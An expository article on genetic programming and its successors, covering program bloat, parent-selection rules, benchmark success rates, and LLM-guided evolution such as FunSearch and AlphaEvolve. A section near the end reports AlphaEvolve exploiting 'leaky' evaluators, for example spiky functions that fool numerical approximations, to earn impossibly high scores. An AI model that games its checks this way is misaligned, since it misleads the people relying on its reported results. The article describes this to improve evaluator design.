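*A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) lists several proposed causes of program growth. Inactive code may protect a program's useful parts from crossover. If 90 of a program's 100 nodes are inactive, most cuts do no harm, so its children tend to keep its score. Programs may also grow because the inactive code that crossover can safely remove tends to sit in small branches near the bottom of a tree, while the replacement branch can be any size. The children that survive are then larger on average. Or programs may grow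 simply because there are far more long ways than short ways to write a program that does the same thing.

Programs could also grow without inactive code. Crossover leaves the average size unchanged, because one child gains the nodes the other loses, but it makes the sizes vary more. Two parents of 10 nodes each might produce children of 2 and 18. If no program with 2 nodes can do the task even roughly, selection discards the small child and the average rises.

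Tackett found in 1994 that programs grew in proportion to the strength of selection, and did not bloat when the search ignored fitness. His result shows that crossover alone doesn't cause bloat, but it doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because all of them involve selection. It is also unclear why Cartesian programs don't bloat even when the genome has plenty of room. Two proposed reasons have failed in experiments.

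The simplest remedy is to limit size or depth, though a common depth limit of 17 still allows a tree of two-argument functions to reach 262,143 nodes. A designer can also prefer the smaller of two programs with equal scores, or treat small size as a second goal alongside accuracy. In linear genetic programming, the system can save time by stripping the inactive lines from a copy of the program before running it. The genome stays intact, so the inactive code remains available for drift.

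How much bloat slows a search depends on the setting. In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2018), Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues studied a search that keeps one program and tries one mutated copy at a time. In one of their two artificial problems, a tree scores a point for each of n variables that appears in it at least as often as its negation. If the starting tree has size T, the expected number of steps grows like T + n log n when the search favors smaller trees, and no faster than T log T + n(log n)³ when it doesn't. Bloat therefore slows the search by at most logarithmic factors on this problem, but the proof doesn't cover crossover or programs whose parts interact.

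### Reusable subroutines

A tree has to include a repeated calculation in full each time it is used. Written with multiplication alone, x¹⁶ needs 16 leaves and 15 multiplications, or 31 nodes. Koza's solution was the automatically defined function, a subroutine that evolves with the main program that calls it. If the search finds a function square(a) = a * a, the main program can be square(square(square(square(x)))), and the two trees have 8 nodes in total.

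A mutation in a subroutine affects every call to it, as with Becker's BrainPlus functions. If the `*` inside `square` becomes a `+`, the program computes 16x instead of x¹⁶. Such a change can improve or ruin many parts of a program at once.

In the basic version of Koza's method, the designer decides in advance how many subroutines a program has and how many arguments each takes. Crossover then exchanges material only between matching parts, so that a piece of a subroutine doesn't end up in a main program where its arguments have no meaning. Push programs can define subroutines as they run. For instance, the system in Helmuth and Spector's *General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (2015) has instructions that tag a piece of code so that the program can call it later.

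### Three rules for choosing parents

Roulette selection, also called fitness-proportionate selection, gives each program a chance of being selected equal to its fitness divided by the total fitness of the population. The rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. It barely separates programs whose scores are close, as in Becker's search for "hi". If one program scores far above the rest, its children can take over the population.

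In tournament selection, the system draws a few programs at random and makes the best one a parent. Only the order of the scores matters, so a program with 511 points always beats one with 510. A larger tournament makes selection stricter. With seven programs per tournament, a program from the worse half of the population can win only if all seven come from that half, which happens once in 2⁷ = 128 tournaments if there are no ties.

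Both rules reduce a program's results on all tests to a single number. Lexicase selection, which Spector introduced in 2012, looks at the tests one at a time:

1. Start with the whole population and put the tests in random order.
2. Keep only the programs with the lowest error on the next test.
3. If one program is left, make it the parent. If several are left, go on to the next test.
4. If the tests run out, pick one of the remaining programs at random.

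The system repeats this for every parent, with a new random order each time. The table shows all three rules applied to a population of three programs. For roulette, a total error e is converted into a fitness of 1/(1 + e), as in *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (Boldi, Bao and colleagues, 2023). Each tournament draws two different programs.

| Program | Errors on the three tests | Total error | Roulette | Tournament | Lexicase |
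|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 9, 9 | 18 | 24% | never | 1/3 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 35% | 1/3 | never |
| C | 9, 0, 1 | 10 | 41% | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If test 1 comes first, lexicase selects A, the only program with no error on that test. If test 2 or test 3 comes first, it selects C. B isn't the best on any test, so lexicase never selects it as a parent. In the tournaments, A loses to both of the others, so B can become a parent by beating A.

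### Why specialists help

A has the worst total, but it handles the first test perfectly, so it may contain code that is right for some inputs. C may contain code that is right for the others, and a child that combines the two could pass all three tests. B's even errors may be much weaker evidence of useful code, since a program can get middling errors on every test by always returning the same number, close to the average correct answer.

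Total error can also completely hide a good partial solution. Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, describe a program that is almost exactly right on one test but crashes on another. The crash adds a penalty of a million, so the program's total error is over a million, while a program that is wrong on every test has a total error of 27.5.

They had noticed something similar in a real run. The task was to replace the spaces in a text with line breaks and count the remaining characters. The first generation with any correct programs had 45 of them, all children of one parent. By total error, that parent was in the worst quarter of its generation, and its own parent had been close to last.

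To test whether this mattered, they removed the programs with the worst totals before each round of selection, keeping between 10% and 100% of the population. On all eight problems, lexicase found fewer solutions as they removed more programs. Tournament selection showed no significant trend on any problem, which is unsurprising because it would rarely have chosen the programs that were removed.

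So lexicase depends on programs with poor totals. Removing them also made the population less varied on most of the problems, which could explain part of the loss. On one problem, however, the population became more varied and lexicase still did worse. Helmuth and colleagues leave open how the specialists' abilities combine in a program that passes every test.

### How the rules compare

Boldi and colleagues tested the rules on six programming exercises with PushGP, a system that evolves Push programs. They ran each combination 50 times per exercise. A run counted as a success only if its final program also passed 1,000 held-out tests, which were not used in the search.

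They also tried down-sampling, in which each generation uses only some of the tests, here 10 of 200. Every run was limited to 60 million program executions, so a run with down-sampling could last for many more generations. Informed down-sampling picks tests that different members of the population solve, to avoid using executions on redundant tests. The table shows the total successes across the six exercises.

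| Selection rule | All 200 tests | 10 random tests | 10 informed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roulette | 0 of 300 | 25 of 300 | 19 of 300 |
| Tournament of 30 | 16 of 300 | 118 of 300 | 129 of 300 |
| Lexicase | 71 of 300 | 154 of 300 | 201 of 300 |

Lexicase does best in every column, but down-sampling matters about as much as the selection rule. Tournament selection using 10 random tests per generation does better than lexicase using all 200.

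Roulette selection has also done poorly on other problems. *Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) ranked 21 selection methods by their success on a set of programming problems. Lexicase with down-sampling had the best average rank, at 2.2. Plain lexicase averaged 6.2, tournament selection 15.2 and roulette 18.3, barely better than choosing parents at random, at 18.9. Becker might therefore have done better with another selection rule, although lexicase would need a separate error for each character, because a search for a fixed text has only one output to score.

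These comparisons all used PushGP. The case for lexicase is weaker in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of measurements. Errors there are usually fractions, so two programs almost never tie, and ordinary lexicase would choose nearly every parent by its result on a single test. Researchers therefore use epsilon-lexicase, which also keeps programs whose error is close to the best.

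*Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared epsilon-lexicase with tournaments on seven small regression datasets. Without down-sampling, tournaments did clearly worse on two of the three artificial datasets, and their programs grew to as much as four times the size. With down-sampling, where each generation used only a tenth of the data, the two rules gave similar errors and the growth largely disappeared. Tournaments took about 40% less time. Geiger and colleagues recommend tournaments with down-sampling for regression, but note that lexicase still seems to work best when the goal is to write programs.

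Newer results suggest that the choice of selection method in regression also depends on what the designer wants besides accuracy. In *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026), epsilon-lexicase did better on 10 datasets and worse on 2 than a tournament that weighs accuracy against simplicity. The tournament was much faster, partly because it favored simpler parents, whose children take less time to run.

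## What genetic programming has reliably produced

A search that makes random choices can succeed once by luck, so one evolved program is weak evidence that the method works. A better measure is the share of independent runs that produce a program that is correct on new inputs. Becker ran each task only once. A team at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, later ran the method enough times to calculate success rates.

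### Becker's method, 25 runs per task

For *Neural Program Synthesis with Priority Queue Training* (2018), Abolafia, Norouzi and colleagues wrote their own version of Becker's genetic algorithm, with roulette selection and the mutation rules from Becker's code. They ran it 25 times on each of 26 tasks, such as adding two numbers, reversing a list or printing "HELLO". Each run could try up to 20 million BF programs, all 100 characters long. They made the search easier by having their interpreter ignore unmatched brackets.

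Most tasks had 16 search tests. Abolafia and colleagues also ran the resulting programs on held-out tests, for a total of 1,000 tests per task. They evaluated random search and their own neural method, priority queue training, in the same way. Priority queue training keeps the ten best programs found so far, trains a small neural network to write programs like them, and updates the list when the network produces a better one. The network starts from random settings and is not trained on code written by people. The table gives averages over the 26 tasks.

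| Method | Runs (of 25) that passed the search tests | Runs (of 25) that passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Genetic algorithm | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Priority queue training | 13.0 | 5.7 |

About one in six runs of the genetic algorithm produced a program that worked on new inputs. For "HELLO", the published results list 12 runs that passed the search tests and 16 that passed all tests. These numbers can't both be right, but correcting either one changes the averages by less than 0.2.

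These results include the comparison with chance that Minsky had asked for and that Becker's experiment lacked. The genetic algorithm found a correct addition program in 18 runs, and random search found one in 2. On a logic function with three inputs, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 18 runs and random search in none. On the easiest tasks the main gain was speed. To find a program that counts the items in a list, the genetic algorithm needed to try 1.2 million programs on average and random search 9 million. However, random search passed all the tests in 10 of its 25 runs and the genetic algorithm in 5 of its 25, a difference that may be due to chance.

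The rerun also helps explain why addition took 35 times as many generations as reversing a string in Becker's results. At 100 programs per generation, that is 9.2 million programs for addition and 260,000 for reversal. In the rerun, addition took 8 million programs on average and reversal 10.9 million, with each failed run counted as 20 million. Becker's reversal program was probably found quickly by luck, although differences in the tests and scoring may have contributed.

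On 15 of the 26 tasks, no run of the genetic algorithm produced a program that passed all the tests. None of the five methods in the study found a program that halves a number.

### The "remove-char" task

One task, "remove-char", is to write a program that copies a list, leaving out every 1. In 21 of 25 runs, the genetic algorithm found a program that passed the tests used in the search, but none of these programs passed the remaining tests. Priority queue training found such a program in 18 runs, and again none passed the rest. For this task, Abolafia and colleagues had used only a few handmade tests in the search.

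A program that a neural variant found in a longer run suggests what went wrong:

`,-[+.,-]+[,.]`

The program reads a number and subtracts 1. If the result isn't 0, the first loop adds the 1 back, prints the number, reads the next number and again subtracts 1. A 1 in the input becomes 0 and ends the loop without being printed. The second loop then prints everything that follows, up to the 0 that marks the end of the input. The list 5, 1, 7 correctly becomes 5, 7. But 5, 1, 7, 1 becomes 5, 7, 1, because the program removes only the first 1. If the list contains no 1, the first loop never ends.

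The program gives the right answer only when the list contains exactly one 1, so the handmade tests apparently included no other kind of list. A longer search would not have fixed this, because the program already had a perfect score. Adding a test list with two 1s would have ruled it out.

Among programs that passed the search tests, the share that also passed the held-out tests varied widely by task. It was 18 of 19 for addition but only 2 of 25 for moving the first item of a list to the end.

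### Two sets of programming exercises

Even simple tasks are laborious in BF, so researchers usually test genetic programming in richer languages, on programming exercises meant for people. The first standard collection, now called PSB1, contains 29 tasks that Helmuth and Spector took from an interactive textbook and a set of student assignments. Most tasks have 100 to 200 tests to guide the search and at least 1,000 held-out tests.

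With lexicase selection, PushGP initially solved 22 of the 29 tasks at least once in 100 runs. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports that PushGP's best results by 2021 included solutions to 25 tasks, and that the average success rate had risen from 23 to 42 runs in 100. Both averages appear to include only those 25 tasks, because the original results average 20 in 100 over all 29.

*Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) collects the results of 54 papers that used PSB1. The table shows the median and best success rates for some of the tasks.

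| Task | What the program must do | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO | Add a whole number and a decimal number | 96% | 100% |
| Smallest | Print the smallest of four whole numbers | 78% | 100% |
| Vector Average | Average a list of numbers | 32.5% | 100% |
| Small or Large | Print "small" below 1,000 and "large" from 2,000 | 6% | 92% |
| Count Odds | Count the odd numbers in a list | 5% | 22% |
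| Scrabble Score | Add up the letter values of a text | 4% | 90% |
| Pig Latin | Move first letters and add "ay" | 0% | 5% |
| Word Stats | Print statistics on the words and sentences in a file | 0% | 0% |

Some of the papers counted only the search tests, so the true rates may be lower. No paper in the survey reported solving Word Stats, Wallis Pi (approximating a quarter of π by multiplying fractions) or Collatz Numbers (counting the terms in a sequence that halves even numbers and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1). Helmuth and Kelly mention that a form of hill-climbing, which uses no population, did solve Collatz Numbers.

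Success rates depend on both the system and the instructions its designers provide, and those instructions account for part of the gap between the median and the best rates. Mirror Image, for example, asks whether one list is the reverse of another. This is easy if the language has an instruction for reversing lists; otherwise the search has to build a loop. Systems that evolve stack programs nearly always solved Mirror Image, while systems that use grammars mostly failed. On Pig Latin, only the grammar systems had any success.

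A program can pass many tests and still be wrong. In the Super Anagrams problem, a program must decide whether one word contains all the letters of another. In Helmuth and Spector's experiment, 14 runs using lexicase selection produced programs that passed all 200 tests used in the search, but none of these programs passed the held-out tests. Helmuth and Kelly suggest that when the only possible answers are true and false, a program can easily be right for the wrong reasons.

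PSB2, the second Program Synthesis Benchmark suite, was designed to be harder than the first. Its 25 tasks come from coding websites and its designers' own courses, and it leaves out any task that PushGP solved in more than 60% of runs. The first experiments solved 13 of the tasks, with an average of 10 successes in 100 runs. The best result was 60 successes, for decoding a message with a substitution cipher.

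In a later study, *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025), PushGP solved 17 tasks with down-sampling and longer runs. It succeeded in more than half of the runs on only five of them. The highest rate was 82%, for Fizz Buzz, which replaces multiples of 3 and 5 with words. On the other twelve, at least four runs in five failed. With 50 search tests instead of 200, PushGP solved 14 tasks.

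PushGP failed to solve six tasks both here and in Helmuth and Kelly's results. These tasks include scoring a game of bowling, giving feedback on a guess in the board game Mastermind, and reversing only the long words in a sentence.

Researchers still use the older suite. *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (2026) evolves programs for Small or Large, a task a person can solve in a few lines of code.

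### The comparison with language models

GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on a language model, appeared in 2021. In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) gave it the written task descriptions from both suites and compared its results with the published ones for genetic programming. Copilot solved 24 tasks on PSB1, while stack-based and grammar-based systems had each solved 25. On PSB2, Copilot solved 15 tasks and genetic programming had solved 17.

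The scoring favored genetic programming. A task counted as solved by genetic programming if any run in any paper had succeeded, and papers usually report 100 runs, while Copilot was allowed at most ten suggestions per task. Genetic programming solved six PSB2 tasks that Copilot didn't, but in fewer than 10% of runs. It could also take days, while Copilot returned suggestions in seconds.

Copilot's training data may have contained solutions to these exercises, which would have given it an advantage of its own. When Sobania and colleagues typed only "Given a number of cents", Copilot completed the description of a coin problem similar to the one in PSB2 and wrote a function for it. Memorization can't explain all of its results, though, because it also solved a version of another exercise in which they had changed the arithmetic.

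The two methods also worked from different specifications. Copilot read a description, while genetic programming used examples whose correct answers someone has to supply. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4o, a 2024 language model from OpenAI, the same kind of examples as PushGP, and also tested it with descriptions. They made 100 attempts per task. An attempt was a single request for GPT-4o and a whole evolutionary search for PushGP.

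| System and specification | PSB2 tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved in more than half of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PushGP, 200 examples | 17 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, 200 examples | 15 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, description | 13 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, description and 200 examples | 18 | 14 |

With examples alone, PushGP and GPT-4o were about equally reliable. GPT-4o was more reliable only when it also had the description, which improved its reliability far more than the number of tasks it could solve at all. PushGP solved five tasks that GPT-4o never did, though none in more than 12% of runs.

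This comparison is already out of date, because researchers now test language-model agents on programs far larger than those PushGP evolves from scratch. One such test is ProgramBench, which *SpecFirst* (2026) describes as a set of 200 command-line programs that includes the SQLite database and the PHP interpreter. An agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It must then write its own version, on which researchers run hundreds of hidden tests.

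### Circuits, formulas and faster software

Genetic programming has had some of its best results outside ordinary programming. Koza wanted to know whether it could compete with human inventors and used patents as the standard. In electronics, a candidate program can describe how to build a circuit, and a simulator can measure how closely the circuit's output matches the desired signal.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Origin of the Patents*, Koza's earlier results duplicated or infringed patents filed between 1917 and 1974. He then turned to patents from 2000 or later, and by the time of the article had matched two and was working on four more. The searches used populations of about half a million programs and ran on a cluster of 1,000 computers.

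Matching a patent shows that the search can reach a design people once considered inventive. The count of matches doesn't give a success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts. Each match also relies on a person to choose a function already known to be useful. Asked when his system would invent something new, Koza said, "I imagine we have done that but we don't know it". Finding out would have required experts to examine tens of thousands of surviving designs.

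Symbolic regression offers better evidence of reliability because researchers can test an evolved formula on points not used in the search. *The Effects of Population Size on the Performance of BEAGLE* (2026) uses a strict version of this test on equations from physics. Each experiment consists of 30 runs, and a run succeeds only if the error is below 0.1% at all 128 held-out points.

*Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* (2026) ran genetic programming five times on 30 formula-fitting tasks that an earlier run of another method had left unsolved. The five runs solved 19, 18, 16, 19 and 21 tasks, so the outcome depended little on luck. The system didn't save the formulas, so they couldn't be checked more strictly on inputs outside the original range.

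That check matters because a formula can fit the data without being the right one. *Minimalist Genetic Programming* (2026) includes three problems in which the search lacked an operator that the true formula needed. The evolved formulas predicted poorly on inputs outside the range used in the search, and ordinary polynomials that fitted the original data well did even worse.

A third use is genetic improvement, which starts from software that already works and searches for a better version, often a faster one. This avoids much of the difficulty of writing a program from nothing, because most of the code can stay as it is and the original program can supply the expected answers for any number of test inputs. But a speed-up may hold only for the kind of input used in the search.

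### Short programs, cheap tests and graded scores

The PSB2 tasks that PushGP solves most often have short solutions. The shortest known program for the substitution cipher has nine instructions, drawn from a set of 151, and there are about 4 × 10¹⁹ sequences of that length. A run in Helmuth and Kelly's experiment tried at most 300,000 programs, yet 60% of runs succeeded. Many longer programs also work, so the task is easier than finding one sequence among 4 × 10¹⁹, but much of the success clearly came from selection. By contrast, the shortest solution found for PSB1's Grade task had 52 instructions, and only 4 runs in 100 succeeded.

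The tests also have to be fast, because each of these runs could execute programs 60 million times. At one second per execution, that would take almost two years on a single processor. Even with tiny programs, Helmuth and Kelly's runs averaged between 95 and 763 seconds per generation, so 300 generations took from about eight hours to more than two and a half days.

The score must reward partial progress, as it does for the Smallest task. A program that returns the smaller of two inputs passes some of the tests, and one that also compares the result with a third input passes more. PSB1's Checksum task doesn't reward progress in this way. For the text "ProgSys", a correct program adds up the character codes to get 727, takes the remainder after division by 64, which is 23, adds 32 to get 55, and prints the character with that code, "7". A program that only gets as far as 727 is much of the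 way to a solution, but its output looks no better than a wrong guess. The median success rate on this task is 0%.

A better scoring method can sometimes turn failure into success. In X-Word Lines, another PSB1 task, a program must produce text with a fixed number of words on each line. Helmuth and Spector first scored programs only by how many single-character edits separated their output from the correct text, and found no solutions. After they added separate scores for the number of line breaks and the number of words per line, 8 of 100 lexicase runs succeeded.

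In their survey, Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf recommend going further and rewarding a program for solving parts of a problem, as Cramer did with multiplication in 1985. A programmer could write a test for each part, but to do that for Checksum, they would have to know that the solution involves a sum and a remainder, and would already have worked out much of the program.

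## Language models as the source of new code

Genetic programming edits code at random, without regard to what the program is for, which largely limits it to short programs. Since 2022, researchers have built systems that keep the cycle of proposing, running and scoring programs but use a language model to write the candidates.

### Informed edits

The eleven-instruction version of Becker's addition program is `,>,[-<+>]<.`. To add three numbers instead of two, it needs seven more instructions, a second `,[-<+>]` after the first loop. There are about two million strings of seven instructions, and inserting the right ones one at a time raises the program's score little or not at all until the new loop is complete. A language model given a Python function that returns `a + b` and a request for a third input can make the whole change in one edit.

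A language model can change a program in large steps that are not random, because it has trained on enormous amounts of code that people wrote. Minsky had objected that the larger steps in Friedberg's follow-up only made the search more random. The model's edits usually run, and they often use a known method. It can also use a task description, an expert's advice or the error message from a failed run, which recovers part of the advantage Turing had hoped for in his child machine.

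The drawback of using a large language model is that it can take a minute or more to write one candidate program, while Becker's computer tried about 17,000 BF programs per second.

### From walking robots to FunSearch

*Evolution through Large Models* (2022) describes an early system of this kind, built by Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained a language model on changes that programmers had saved on the code-sharing site GitHub, then used it to mutate Python programs. In a first test, they planted bugs in a small working program. With five bugs, ordinary genetic-programming mutation never repaired the program in a single step, while the model sometimes did. In the main experiment, each program described a simulated walking robot, and its score was the distance the robot covered. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for a task absent from the model's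 training data.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, applied the method to open problems in mathematics. A person writes most of the program, and the search changes only one function, of up to 10 or 20 lines. One problem is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, without any three in a line. The evolved function ranks the points, and fixed code goes down the ranking and adds each point that doesn't form a line with two already chosen. In eight dimensions this gave 512 points, 16 more than the previous record.

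FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. The usual rule, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 20 standard test sequences. Best Fit used 5.8% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 5.3% more.

### The parts of AlphaEvolve

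FunSearch needed millions of samples from a small language model, and larger models brought no benefit. Its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can edit whole files with hundreds of lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system needs only thousands of samples and that its results improve with better models. It can also spend hours evaluating one candidate, whereas FunSearch needed tests that finished within 20 minutes on one processor.

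The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Special comments mark the only blocks of code that AlphaEvolve may change. The starting program must run, but it can be as crude as a few functions that return constants.

Each prompt contains the program to improve, several earlier programs and their scores. The user can add equations, code or research papers. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* advises keeping this material under 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) because longer texts lead to worse edits.

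The model outputs replacements, each containing the exact lines to remove and the new lines to put in their place. In the 2025 experiments, AlphaEvolve used two of Google's models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.

Evaluation runs in stages. Each new program first runs on small tests that need little computation, and only programs that do well go on to harder ones. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that in OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, about 12% of the model's edits passed all the stages. Early rejections cut the computation to roughly an eighth of what full testing would have taken.

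The archive of earlier programs divides the population into islands that evolve separately, and uses a method called MAP-Elites to keep the best program of each of many types. *RankEvolve* (2026), in which a similar system evolves methods for searching documents, describes a simple version. Each island sorts its programs into a grid by code length and by how much their text differs from the rest of the population. A new program gets a place only if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. A program with a mediocre score can therefore survive because it is unusually short or unlike the others, much as lexicase selection keeps specialists. From time to time, the best programs on each island move to neighboring islands.

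### One candidate through the cycle

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the process with a program that trains a neural network to classify images.

1. The archive supplies the program to improve, which has an accuracy of 0.862 and an average score of 0.624. It also supplies an earlier program with an average of 0.513.
2. AlphaEvolve puts the code and scores of both into a prompt and asks for a new idea.
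3. The model answers that the network has only three blocks of layers and would benefit from more capacity. It proposes two replacements, one that increases the number of blocks to six and one that changes the training method to keep the network's internal numbers small.
4. AlphaEvolve finds the quoted lines in the program and swaps in the new ones.
5. The evaluator trains the altered network, starting with a small test that would expose a crash.
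6. If the program does well enough, it enters the archive with its scores and may appear in later prompts.

The model's explanation sounds reasonable, but AlphaEvolve does not check it. A larger network can do worse on new images, and if it does, the low score counts against the edit regardless of the explanation.

### Results and their baselines

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, which takes 48 multiplications of single numbers and works for complex numbers. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 arrangement of smaller matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Before AlphaEvolve, mathematicians knew methods that took fewer than 49, but those can't be applied repeatedly to multiply larger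 matrices.

The saving grows with repeated use. A 1,024×1,024 matrix has five levels of 4×4 blocks, so the number of multiplications falls by 1 − (48/49)⁵, or about 10%. The new method is slower for matrices of real numbers at any practical size, because it converts them to complex numbers, and each complex multiplication takes at least three real multiplications.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for multiplication methods by numerical optimization, rather than evolving the method directly. The changes that led to the new results took 15 mutations. The evaluator rounded every number in a proposed method to a whole or half number before checking it, so an approximate solution could not pass as an exact one. The same approach improved the records for 13 other matrix sizes, but for two 3×3 matrices it only matched the known record of 23 multiplications.

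Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and a follow-up one year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), list practical results. The table gives some of them.

| Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs in Google's data centers | Scheduling without the new rule | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered |
| Matrix multiplication in training Gemini | Google's existing code | 23% faster |
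| FlashAttention, a core routine in language models | Code already optimized by a compiler | Up to 32.5% faster |
| Finding workable settings for a power grid | A neural network that succeeded in 14% of cases | Over 88% |
| Detecting variants in DNA | Google's earlier error-correction model | 30% fewer errors |
| Circuits for a quantum computer | Conventionally optimized circuits | A tenth of the error |
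| Planning delivery routes at FM Logistic | The company's heavily optimized routes | 10.4% more efficient |

A large gain in one routine can be a small gain overall. The 23% speed-up shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies the routine had taken about 5% of the training time. The baselines also differ in strength. A method that fails in 86% of cases leaves far more room for improvement than delivery routes that people have already optimized.

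The 2026 account also reports better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, without giving the values. A Ramsey number is the smallest number of points for which a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. For example, if every pair of points is joined by a red or blue line, six points always contain a triangle of one color, but five need not. One coloring that avoids the pattern is enough to prove a lower bound, and a program can construct such a coloring and a computer can check it.

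These lists contain only successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Novikov and colleagues report that, on more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

### A trial on 67 mathematical problems

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) extended this to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and reported the failures too. Most of the problems involve finding an object, such as an arrangement of points or a function, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible.

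The researchers usually ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. The evolved program searches for an object instead of producing one directly. It has a time limit of, say, 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow request to the language model can then lead to millions of fast trials. Each new program starts from the best object found so far, so early programs tend to make large improvements and later ones fine adjustments.

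In generalizer mode, the program has to solve a problem for every size n, and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a formula that people can study. The table shows a mix of results from the trial.

| Problem | Best known | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| How closely a function's overlap with its own mirror image, at varying shifts, can resemble a rectangular block (1 is perfect) | 0.8892 | 0.961 |
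| Squared size of a set of numbers whose differences include 1 to n, divided by n (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| A constant in the Hardy–Littlewood inequality (higher is better) | 1.5675 (proved exact) | 1.5080 |
| Smallest distance between 200 points spread over a sphere (higher is better) | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |

A quick experiment with AlphaEvolve reached 0.8962, and then two other mathematicians independently reached 0.9016 with methods that follow the slope of the score. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer. It found that slope-following methods worked well and combined them with other techniques to produce a function with 50,000 steps that scored 0.961.

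Expert advice helped AlphaEvolve a great deal. In the problem about the set of differences, it could not beat the old record until the mathematicians gave it code for a known construction. In a problem about sets of points in a finite geometry with q² points, its first attempts left out on the order of q log q points. After the mathematicians told it that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without explaining how, it immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually sets that left out nearly q^1.5.

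Some of the quick successes probably came from the model's memory. Given the formula for a classical inequality, the model proposed the right function, a bell curve, within a couple of tries. An ordinary optimizer would have returned a list of numbers that approximates the curve. To make recall harder, Georgiev and colleagues hid the subject of a problem about prime numbers and said only that the score was related to number theory. AlphaEvolve still found the relevant function but scored only 0.938, below a bound of 0.9926 that mathematicians obtained in the 19th century.

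The search also led the mathematicians to discover a mistake of their own. They believed they knew the full range of values for which a certain inequality holds, and expected AlphaEvolve to find polynomials that ruled out all other values. When it couldn't rule out as many as they expected, they noticed that they had overlooked a condition in the problem. This led them to conjecture two inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

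AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several famous conjectures, including Sendov's on the roots of polynomials. This is weak evidence that they are true, since a counterexample may exist outside the range of the search. AlphaEvolve constructs examples and can't by itself prove a statement about all cases. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof for one construction in three dimensions, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proofs for four and five dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

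On one simple problem, many runs with a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, although the cheap model needed about twice as many requests as an expensive one. On the finite-geometry problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Combining cheap and expensive models sometimes worked better than using only expensive ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

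### Loopholes in the checkers

In the first problem of the trial, AlphaEvolve had to find a function whose overlap with a shifted copy of itself stays large for every shift from 0 to 1. The overlap is an integral, which the evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and earned impossibly high scores. For instance, a method that samples a function at fixed points will overrate one with narrow spikes at those points. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that they should have allowed only functions made of steps of fixed width, as they did for the related problems.

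The mathematicians found similar "leaky" evaluators elsewhere. If a function has to stay positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the function can dip below zero between them. Some evaluators relied on answers from a cheap language model, and AlphaEvolve exploited its errors. For one problem, the mathematicians compared a fast evaluator, which used rounded numbers and had loopholes, with a slower one that used exact fractions. For another, they searched with a coarse set of test points and checked the final results with a finer one.

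A correct score can still guide a search poorly. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that each touches all the others. Counting the pairs that touch gives no credit for a near miss. Georgiev and colleagues therefore scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search went faster and succeeded more often.

Some users took a few hours on average to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists who spent many months discovering constraints they had left unstated and finding scores that led to valid solutions.

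### What evolution adds

AlphaEvolve's results come from a language model, an evaluator and an evolutionary search working together, so they don't show how much the search contributes. Open-source versions make this easier to test. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for instance, presents one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems.

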